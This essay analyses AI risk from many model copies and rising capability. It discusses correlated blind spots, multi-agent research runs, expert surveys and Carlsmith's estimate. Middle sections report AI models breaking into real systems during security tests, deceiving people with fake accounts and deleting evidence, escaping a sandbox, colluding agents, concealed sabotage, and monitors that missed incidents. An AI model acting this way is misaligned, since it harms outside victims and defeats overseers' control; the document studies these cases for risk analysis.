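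Shared flaws also make it harder for copies to check one another. Let $p$ be the chance that a reviewer misses a dangerous error, and let $\beta$ be the fraction of those misses that come from a blind spot all the reviewers share. The chance that three reviewers all miss the error is roughly

$$\beta p+\big[(1-\beta)p\big]^3.$$

Safety engineers use similar formulas for backup equipment that can fail for a common reason. If three reviewers each miss 10% of errors and share no blind spots, only 0.1% of errors will get past all three. If a tenth of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, about 1.1% will get past, and adding a hundred more reviewers won't bring that below 1%. If the reviewers are identical in every way that matters, 10% will get past no matter how many reviewers there are.

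These numbers are invented, and real copies don't always behave identically, since they get different instructions and information. Companies can also use models from several developers, which probably helps, but models trained on much of the same text may make some of the same mistakes.

One large safety advantage of identical copies is that a developer can correct the model once and replace them all. An airline that discovers a bad habit among its pilots has to retrain them one by one. Copying should therefore make common mistakes easier to eliminate, since somebody will notice them. The dangerous mistakes are those so rare that nobody sees them before the model is running everywhere.

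### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Thousands of copies worked on the Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI published in September 2026. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out smooth to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. OpenAI's agents proved that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how they did it. On September 1, the company started the agents on several open problems, using a model it had begun training four days earlier. Staff divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another. They asked some groups to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't.

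Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this result. The staff encouraged groups of agents to try different approaches, used a coding tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and shared them with the others. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when it became available. The successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

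The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. If 10,000 agents had worked the whole time, they would have done 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. Each agent would have written about 41 tokens a second, several times faster than people talk, and sent about three messages an hour.

OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If the total was $5 million, each agent cost less than $6 an hour, far less than a mathematician. At least for this kind of work, AI seems to have passed the point of matching human ability at human cost.

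The run shows that thousands of copies can already work together productively on a hard problem. How much the number of copies helped is unclear, because OpenAI reported no comparison with 1,000 agents. The success of the group of 100 suggests that the new model mattered a great deal. People also chose the problems, moved the agents around and decided when to pool their ideas.

Shared mistakes are also unusually easy to catch in mathematics. If 10,000 copies of a model all make the same error in a formal proof, the proof checker Lean will still reject the proof, because it checks each step independently of the model. No similar checker exists for a business strategy or a plan to repair a power grid.

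The dispute over credit may be another example of shared knowledge. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its release, but it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models. If so, something a model learned from two users became available to thousands of copies without anybody planning it.

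### Where human power comes from

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace questions how much power intelligence brings by comparing Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob owes his power to millions of other people, who shared what they discovered and built a society that lets them cooperate. An AI with human intelligence but no access to that knowledge or society could do almost nothing.

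Even within one society, Grace doubts that extra intelligence brings much more power. She cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. The Manhattan Project took 100,000 people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists ever. So we shouldn't expect an AI slightly cleverer than a person to produce better weapons than a whole society could.

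This is a strong argument against fearing one clever machine, but it makes Karnofsky's argument about copies more plausible. If people became powerful through numbers, cooperation and shared knowledge, an AI with many copies could have all three. Grace's own best guess is that AI systems would easily do better than humans at coordinating and at extracting information from what humanity knows. She adds that the danger depends on how much thinking the AIs do in total and how much of it goes towards their own goals, and that the argument for catastrophe doesn't establish either amount.

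Her other doubts apply to large numbers of copies too:

- AIs may not keep what they earn. If a company rents out a million copies, the money goes to the company.
- People may refuse to let AIs own property, sign contracts or hold positions of authority.
- People with good AI tools may be nearly as capable as AI agents, especially on large and important tasks.
- Employers may prefer people they trust to an AI whose aims they don't understand.

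Karnofsky replies that AIs could get around the legal obstacles by recruiting human allies to rent servers and buy property for them. He also thinks it would not help much if many companies and governments had their own AIs, because he assumes the AIs would cooperate with each other against people. Much of his argument depends on that assumption. Plots among people often fail because the plotters can't trust each other. Copies of one model might trust each other more easily, since each could predict what the others would do, but they would still have to communicate without anybody noticing. The agents in OpenAI's run cooperated openly, through channels their developers had given them.

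Grace also imagined a future in which AI makes science extremely fast, except in fields such as medicine where thinking wasn't the main bottleneck. The Navier–Stokes result fits this because a proof needs only thought, whereas 10,000 copies can't make a patient respond to a drug any sooner. But some accidents can happen with little more than thought and access to a computer. Grace concluded that it was reasonable to worry about AI and that catastrophe was not overwhelmingly likely. Most of her doubts are about whether AIs could take power, so they offer less reassurance about a mistake shared by systems that people have already put in charge of something.

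### Institutions and slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the fullest case that society would limit the harm. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that the power of AI systems matters, not their intelligence. They expect AI to keep getting more capable indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from gaining dangerous power.

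They don't rely on a person approving every action. They think that such a person would soon approve everything without looking, or that a company with less careful methods would win the business. They prefer controls that engineers already use elsewhere:

- giving each system access only to what its task requires
- monitoring that alerts a person when behaviour changes
- circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit
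- making actions reversible where possible

These controls would work on a million copies as well as on one if companies applied them everywhere. Karnofsky doubts that controls would hold against a large population of AIs. He suggests that copies could exploit security holes in a company's servers and appear to do their jobs while working on something else. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to a similar worry about deception by pointing out that defenders can use AI too and can look inside the system they suspect. As the reviewer formula shows, AI monitors help much less if they share the blind spots of the AI they watch.

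Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slow. Electric power took nearly 40 years to raise productivity noticeably, because owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

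Narayanan and Kapoor think this slowness gives people time to find faults. People would stop using a robot that stole paper clips because somebody asked for them quickly long before they put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor also think markets often punish carelessness, and point to self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence. Both arguments are convincing for faults that show up often. But a flaw that appears once in 1,000 years could pass every early test, and the company that sold the system might have an excellent reputation until it failed. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a related danger, that one AI agent could control almost every consumer device and destroy data on a catastrophic scale if it misbehaved. This is one reason they want many smaller systems instead of a few dominant ones.

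Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view so far that AI is adopted slowly. Derek Thompson, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), agreed that AI was changing work slowly. American economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But Thompson thought the dangers of AI might still justify extraordinary government measures. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that it would be better to strengthen whatever AI might damage, such as hospitals and power grids. They also noted that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. The same seems true of an agent that escapes its owner's control, because only one organization needs to have deployed it.

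Adoption can also be very fast inside an AI company. OpenAI ran thousands of agents to prove theorems, using a model that had been in training for days. It says it isolated and monitored them, and proving theorems gave them no power over anyone. But a company that can do this for mathematics could do it for other work, and the decades factories took to adopt electricity are a poor guide to how long that would take.

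Current agents' need for supervision also limits what large numbers of them can do. In February 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and a colleague proposed measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability had lagged behind (summarized by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center). An August essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, listed in their *At a glance*, concluded from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Citing OpenAI's own figures, the investor Tomasz Tunguz reports that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully there still needed human intervention. He also calculates that a 40-fold rise in spending on computing produced only three times as many hours of work. This suggests that dividing the available computing power by the amount each copy needs can greatly overstate how much work gets done.

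Suppose that 320 million copies each did one such task a day, and that half of the tasks needed ten minutes of a person's time. The copies' owners would need about 3.3 million full-time supervisors. The owners could instead run fewer copies, wait for more reliable ones, or have supervisors give each task less attention. In that last case, a supervisor might approve a mistake in ten seconds instead of catching it.

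## Whether more capable systems cause fewer accidents or worse ones

If an AI became reliable enough to need less supervision, its owners would probably supervise it less and give it more work, including more important work. A more reliable AI could therefore do more harm in total. We can split the expected harm over some period into three factors:

$$H = N \times p \times S.$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks people give the system, $p$ is the fraction in which it does something harmful, and $S$ is the average severity of those harmful actions. The equation is true by definition, so it doesn't predict whether harm will rise or fall. The following example uses invented numbers.

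| | Weaker system | Stronger system |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Rate of harmful actions | 8% | 0.8% |
| Average severity | 1 | 5 |
| Expected harm per task | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Total expected harm | 80 | 4,000 |

The stronger system is ten times less likely to do harm in any one task, but it does fifty times as much harm overall. To keep the total at 80, its rate would have to fall by another factor of 50, to 0.016%.

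Each task is still half as dangerous as before, so a customer who wants one job done should choose the stronger system. The comparison also depends on who would otherwise have done the work. If people would have done the other 99,000 tasks themselves, with an expected harm of 0.05 per task, they would have caused 4,950 units of harm, and handing the work to the stronger system would be an improvement. Two people may therefore agree about all the facts even though one says AI is getting safer and the other says it is getting more dangerous.

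Average severity is the hardest factor to measure because it may depend on events that haven't happened yet. An average of 5 could mean that every harmful action has a severity of 5, or that 999 in 1,000 have a severity of 1 and the last has a severity of 4,001. The stronger system in the table takes about 800 harmful actions. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a disaster, there is a 45% chance that none of them is. The system's owners would then conclude that its failures were no worse than the weaker system's.

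### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released, by a significant margin and on essentially every dimension it could measure, but thought it probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Anthropic explained this by comparing two mountain guides. An experienced guide is more careful than a novice, but clients hire her for harder climbs and she can take them to more dangerous places, which can more than cancel out her added care.

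Anthropic gave three reasons why ability had increased the risk:

- A more capable model can do more damage when it acts on a bad aim or misunderstands a request. This raises $S$.
- It often uses methods that an average user would not expect, so casual checks are less likely to catch a mistake before it does damage.
- People can usually trust it with more, so they give it more freedom and more powerful tools, and watch it less closely. This can raise both $N$ and $S$.

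There is fairly good evidence that the rate of harmful actions fell. In one test, the model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, under time pressure and with nobody to ask. Another AI simulates the computer system, so nothing real can break. Mythos Preview took destructive actions 0.3% of the time. It was ineffective in another 0.5% of cases, for example because it gave up without looking for a safe solution, so its low rate of destruction was not the result of refusing to work. Anthropic called both results a significant improvement on all its previous models. But at that rate, a company whose agents faced 1,000 such situations a day would still see about three destructive actions.

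For a second test, Anthropic found real coding sessions in which Mythos Preview or its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. It cut each record off just before the destructive step and had both models continue from there. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model's sessions they were continuing.

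Outside testers found an exception when they gave models the record of a job in which the AI had already begun to undermine safety research. Opus 4.6 continued the sabotage in 3% of cases, an early version of Mythos Preview in 12% and a later version in 7%. When Mythos Preview continued, its output conflicted with its private reasoning 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview never started such sabotage on its own in these tests. But a model that rarely starts misbehaving may still do more damage when it does, if it is also more likely to continue and to hide it.

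The evidence on severity comes from individual incidents rather than measurements. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents while using the model internally, nearly all of them with earlier versions. When a researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation, the model shut down all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another version posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In a test, a simulated user told a version to escape from a secured computer and find a way to message the researcher. The model escaped and emailed the researcher, then posted details of the escape on several public websites without being asked.

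The model's ability clearly made this incident worse, because a model that couldn't escape would have had nothing to post. Shutting down everybody's evaluations took much less skill. An older model with the same access might have done it too, so the severity of that accident came partly from the decision to give the model that access. According to Anthropic, even these earlier versions were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. This is consistent with a falling $p$ and a rising $S$, but Anthropic didn't quantify severity, so nobody can calculate whether $p \times S$ rose.

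Anthropic's use of Mythos Preview supports the prediction about trust. The company says it came to use the model quite broadly because of its reliability, often with more powerful tools and less frequent human involvement than before. Behaviour related to deception had fallen by more than half compared with Opus 4.6. But if a rate halves, doubling the amount of work cancels the improvement, even if no single failure gets worse.

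Anthropic had not expected the more serious incidents. It had spent 24 hours reviewing an early version before its staff began using it widely, but it had difficulty imitating long sessions on networked computers in its automated tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* concludes that testing before release is still necessary but that developers should rely more on gradual deployment and live monitoring. That seems right, although it means people will discover some failures only after they happen.

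### Break-ins during security tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the real systems of three outside organizations during security tests. In these tests, a model reads a fictional scenario and tries to retrieve a secret piece of data from a practice machine. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and published a longer assessment in September.

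| Model | What it did | How it interpreted its situation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, then used one victim's login details to enter a security company's live database | Kept saying that the internet was simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Knew that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it |
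| Internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts | Decided that it was on a copy of the entire internet, then realised that it wasn't and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in the same depth |

Mythos 5 did less damage than it might have. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new software to inspect it. The site that hosted the malicious package removed it within an hour, and the model was preparing another when its session ran out of time.

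In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models said they believed their targets were part of a simulation. It later decided it had put too much weight on these statements. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run, one piece at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified what it was already doing. Anthropic had seen a milder case in Claude Fable 5, which described price-fixing as unethical and later made excuses for doing it in a business simulation.

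Anthropic also found recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm. Researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run from just before the model committed to its plan, and added evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it took actions outside the practice area about 45% of the time with or without this evidence. It consistently abandoned the original route only when the computer's output included an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan in 22% of replays.

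Another experiment suggests that the model kept going partly because it was already in the middle of acting. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more steps since. A human-level AI might similarly understand an instruction perfectly but give it less weight as the work goes on.

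In all four incidents, the models were trying to complete the exercise. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond it, no attempt to escape oversight and no coordination between agents. So the incidents are much better examples of harm from a badly pursued task than of an AI seeking power.

The incidents were also rare. Anthropic's first count found three in 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000. A later search that started from about 481 million records found no further incidents of similar or worse severity. But when Anthropic simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time.

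Both figures can be right, because a model's overall rate depends on which tasks it gets. If $w_k$ is the share of tasks of kind $k$, and $p_k$ is the rate of harmful actions in those tasks, then

$$p=\sum_k w_k\,p_k.$$

Suppose one task in 50,000 creates a situation like this one, and the model does harm in 80% of those situations and nowhere else. Its overall rate of harm is then 0.0016%, and someone who tested it on 1,000 ordinary tasks would almost certainly find no harm. The rate would also rise if people gave the same model stranger tasks. Anthropic had never tested the model on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its limits.

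### Other developers' and testers' incidents

Mythos 5 behaved worse in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI had deliberately connected the model to the internet and tested it without the security safeguards Anthropic adds to its public models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model exceeded the intended limits in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) says that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

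The Record reports that when another user publicly identified the malware, the model removed evidence, claimed that it had included the code by accident, and arranged more fake endorsements. AISI concluded that the incident was serious but caused no real-world harm. The model was still trying to solve its exercise, but was now deceiving people to solve it. The lack of concealment in Anthropic's four cases therefore doesn't show that Mythos 5 would never conceal its actions.

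In a much larger incident in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the solutions to a security test, according to The Decoder. An independent investigation by METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 of them attacked the company directly over six days, and that people had previously believed only one or two were involved. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

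This weakens one doubt about Karnofsky's argument, that copies of an AI would find it hard to cooperate without permission. It doesn't support his whole scenario, since the agents were trying to pass a test, not to take over. But hundreds of agents working together on a bad idea can do more damage than one, even if none of them is more likely to misbehave than before.

CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more incidents, across all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. METR now wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the causes of the worst ones. This would also help researchers judge how severe the incidents are, which they can't do from single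 dramatic stories.

### Whether intelligence or training made the difference

A newer model usually differs from an older one in both ability and training. If it behaves better, this could be because it understands more or because its developers trained it better. Comparing models of similar ability helps separate these explanations.

Anthropic's internal research model and Mythos 5 were roughly equal in capability but behaved differently in similar circumstances. The research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, stopped immediately when it found out that it was, and admitted its biased reasoning when researchers questioned it. Mythos 5 never checked systematically. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since the research model continued the attack in most replays and may have stopped the first time by luck.

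Anthropic changed how it trained Mythos Preview at several points in response to bad behaviour in early versions, and saw none of the severe kinds in the final version. The versions probably differed somewhat in ability too, but the training changes are the more obvious explanation. An experiment gives more direct evidence of the effect of training. When Anthropic added more alignment exercises to a model's reward-based training, biased reasoning fell on a test that was not part of the training.

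These comparisons suggest that training strongly affects how often a model behaves badly, while ability affects how far it gets when it does. Mythos 5 spent most of its run trying to overcome obstacles to publishing its software, and kept trying for more than a thousand actions. A weaker model with the same poor judgement would probably have failed.

Greater ability doesn't reliably bring better judgement. Mythos 5 was more willing than any other model in Anthropic's tests to act against outsiders or leave its practice area. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did these things roughly 30% of the time, while Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Anthropic thinks better training may explain part of the improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate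 how often they would harm real victims.

Tests could also understate the rate of harmful actions, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. If a model recognises three tests out of four and behaves perfectly in those, its real rate of harmful actions is four times the measured rate. More capable models will probably be better at telling tests from real work, which would make falling rates harder to interpret.

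Even if the improvement is entirely real, a fall from 80% to 30% is only a factor of about 2.7, so people could cancel it by giving the models 2.7 times as many tasks of this kind. Anthropic said in April that, without further progress, its methods could easily be inadequate for much more advanced systems. For current systems, its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that expected harm from the misalignment Anthropic knows about is low.

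### Accidents in ordinary use

In the security tests, models were told to attack something, which ordinary users rarely ask for. Anthropic therefore thinks such behaviour is unlikely in everyday work. Its public products also have safeguards that the test models lacked. Anthropic found that the security filters on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that the filters in its coding product would have blocked two of them.

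A different kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and that nobody could get hurt. More monitors of this kind would probably make the same mistake.

At least one reported accident in everyday use resembles the security incidents. Someone in Australia asked an AI agent to book a place in an early morning gym class. Without the user intending it, the agent hacked into the gym's system and removed another person's reservation, according to media reports cited in Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The security expert Bruce Schneier said we are seeing a lot more of this "genie-like behavior", in which a wish comes true in an unexpected way.

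The harm was small, and a secondhand account of one incident doesn't tell us how often agents do such things. But the case shows that ability can raise $p$ as well as $S$. A harmful action requires that the agent try it and that it succeed, so

$$p = P(\text{tries})\times P(\text{succeeds}\mid\text{tries}).$$

An agent that can get past obstacles needs better judgement than one that can't if it is to be equally safe. A booking program that couldn't hack anything would have told its user that the class was full. If training reduces the chance that an agent chooses a harmful action from 2% to 1%, but greater skill raises the chance that it can carry the action out from 10% to 60%, the accident rate triples, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

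The incidents at Anthropic in which a model published internal material or shut down everyone's evaluations also happened during ordinary work, when nobody had asked the model to attack anything. Neither accident required much hacking skill. So Anthropic is probably right that elaborate break-ins will be rarer in normal use, but that is little reassurance about an agent that already has permission to delete files or stop programs.

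### Erratic failures and steady ones

Severity also depends on whether a system fails in the same way every time. An AI that consistently pursues a wrong goal may do more lasting damage than one that makes a different mistake each time, because its errors all push in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

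$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Suppose the right water level for a dam is 50 metres. One AI always sets it to 52, while another sets it to 48 half the time and 52 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 4, but the first AI's error is all bias and the second's is all variance.

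For multiple-choice questions, where a model gives each option a probability, Hägele and colleagues used an equivalent formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(y,f)]=D(y\,\|\,\bar f)+\mathbb{E}[D(\bar f\,\|\,f)].$$

Here $y$ is the right answer, $f$ is the set of probabilities from one attempt, and $\bar f$ is a kind of average over all attempts. $\mathrm{CE}$, the cross-entropy, is a standard measure of error for probabilities, and $D$ measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance. The researchers call variance as a share of total error "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every error is consistent and 1 if the errors have no consistent direction.

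Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several sizes of Qwen3 on science and general knowledge questions, real programming problems and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became.

This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But when Hägele and colleagues compared answers to the same question, those with longer than usual reasoning were still substantially more incoherent, although about as accurate. Developers' settings for making a model reason longer, however, slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, perhaps because the settings make models better at correcting themselves.

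The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the target before they learned to move towards it reliably.

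Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error without causing more erratic accidents. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.05 for each. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises from 25% to 50%, but total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and variance halves.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AIs may sometimes misbehave unpredictably and cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. If so, the most extreme risks would be lower, because a takeover would require many systems to keep to the same plan for a long time. But a single erratic action by an AI at a power company could still cause a blackout.

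The security incidents show why an "incoherent" failure may be less chaotic than it sounds. Suppose that a model either does harm or doesn't, and does so in a fraction $p$ of attempts at the same task. Its squared bias is $p^2$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$, so the share of its error that comes from variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{p^2+p(1-p)}=1-p.$$

By this measure, the failures of Mythos 5 in Anthropic's simulation are 20% incoherent, while those of the two newer models are 70% incoherent. In AISI's tests, nine of 43 runs were harmful, which would make the failures 79% incoherent. But a model that fails unpredictably from one run to the next can still pursue a harmful plan with great persistence within a single run. In one of those nine runs, the model invented supporters, answered an accusation and tried to hide the evidence, all in pursuit of one plan.

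However, inconsistent failures are easier to guard against. In an experiment with o4-mini, averaging the answers from $E$ attempts divided the variance by $E$ and left the bias unchanged. Similarly, if an agent can take an irreversible action only when three independent runs all choose it, a 21% chance of a harmful choice falls to about 1%, but an 80% chance falls only to 51%. Hägele and colleagues note that agents usually can't repeat an action in the real world and average the results, so the runs have to be compared before the agent acts.

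The study is also limited because its tasks had clear right answers and, the researchers believe, the models' training objectives matched them fairly well. They warn that where the objective is wrong, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models get better at pursuing it, so they think their findings make research on reward hacking more important. The model in METR's experiment failed fairly consistently, usually cheating even when its instructions asked it not to, and a more capable model trained on the same flawed objective might cheat even more consistently.

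## How the definition changes the risk estimate

People who disagree about the risk from human-level AI are often picturing different AIs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the description of the AI can change researchers' answers. In autumn 2023, it surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Only 15% of those invited took part, but the journal version (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues) found that most groups had responded at similar rates.

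### Every task and every occupation

Grace and colleagues asked in two ways when machines would be able to do all human work. Some respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for "full automation of labor", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers told both groups to consider only what would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

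| Machines can do | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too. The milestone for occupations should therefore come no later than the one for tasks, yet the surveyed researchers put it 69 years later. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found a gap of more than 60 years.

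Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but this would probably explain the whole gap only if respondents thought a major disruption very likely. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that machines would take over late. People who have just pictured a surgeon may find full automation harder to imagine than people who have only read the words "every task". Respondents may also have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or ignored the instruction about adoption.

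The format of the answer also changed the dates. Half of the respondents gave the year by which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the others gave the probability for a given year. For machines that can do every task, the 50% date was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second.

These dates are more useful as evidence of how wording affects answers than as forecasts. The same researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's agents did it in about three. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that experts in another survey were still divided in 2025. A quarter gave an 81% chance of AI solving such a problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. The 2024 wave of the original survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580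 researchers*, also moved towards earlier dates.

### What the researchers said about very bad outcomes

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that machines able to do every task will exist, and to judge the long-run effect on humanity. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and 38% gave at least a 10% chance.

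Respondents also received one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause named in the question | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

People asked about the chance of a disaster from losing control of AI gave higher probabilities than people asked about a disaster from AI advances in general. But losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could lead to disaster, so it can't be the more probable of the two. Naming a particular way for things to go wrong may have made disaster easier to imagine.

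AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey reasonably points out that four differently worded questions all produced medians of 5% or 10%, a much smaller variation than in the date estimates. However, all four asked about outcomes of roughly the same severity. A study that Grace and colleagues cite found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing the odds of some other unlikely events.

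The survey's closest evidence on accidents such as a regional blackout or a ruined company, whose chances respondents were not asked to estimate, is a question about the traits that at least some leading AI systems will have in 2043. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals. Of the 11 traits, taking actions to gain power was the only one that the median respondent considered less likely than not. So these researchers seem to have been more confident that some systems would have traits that could lead to an accident than traits that could lead to a takeover.

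### Carlsmith's estimate, step by step

An alternative to asking for one overall number is to divide the argument into steps and estimate each one. Carlsmith did this in 2021 for the argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity. He avoided the term "human-level" and described the systems he was worried about by three properties:

- Advanced capability: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring a lot of power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and business strategy.
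- Planning: they use a model of the world to make plans in pursuit of objectives, and they carry out those plans.
- Strategic awareness: they understand, about as well as people do, what would happen if they gained more computing power or if somebody tried to switch them off.

These systems don't have to be good at everything, so one that was excellent at hacking but bad at cooking could qualify. The Go program AlphaGo doesn't qualify, because it plans but has no model of anything beyond the board. A model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it does so to advance an objective of its own.

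Carlsmith then gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps hold. The last column multiplies them together.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given earlier steps | Chance that all steps so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
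| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

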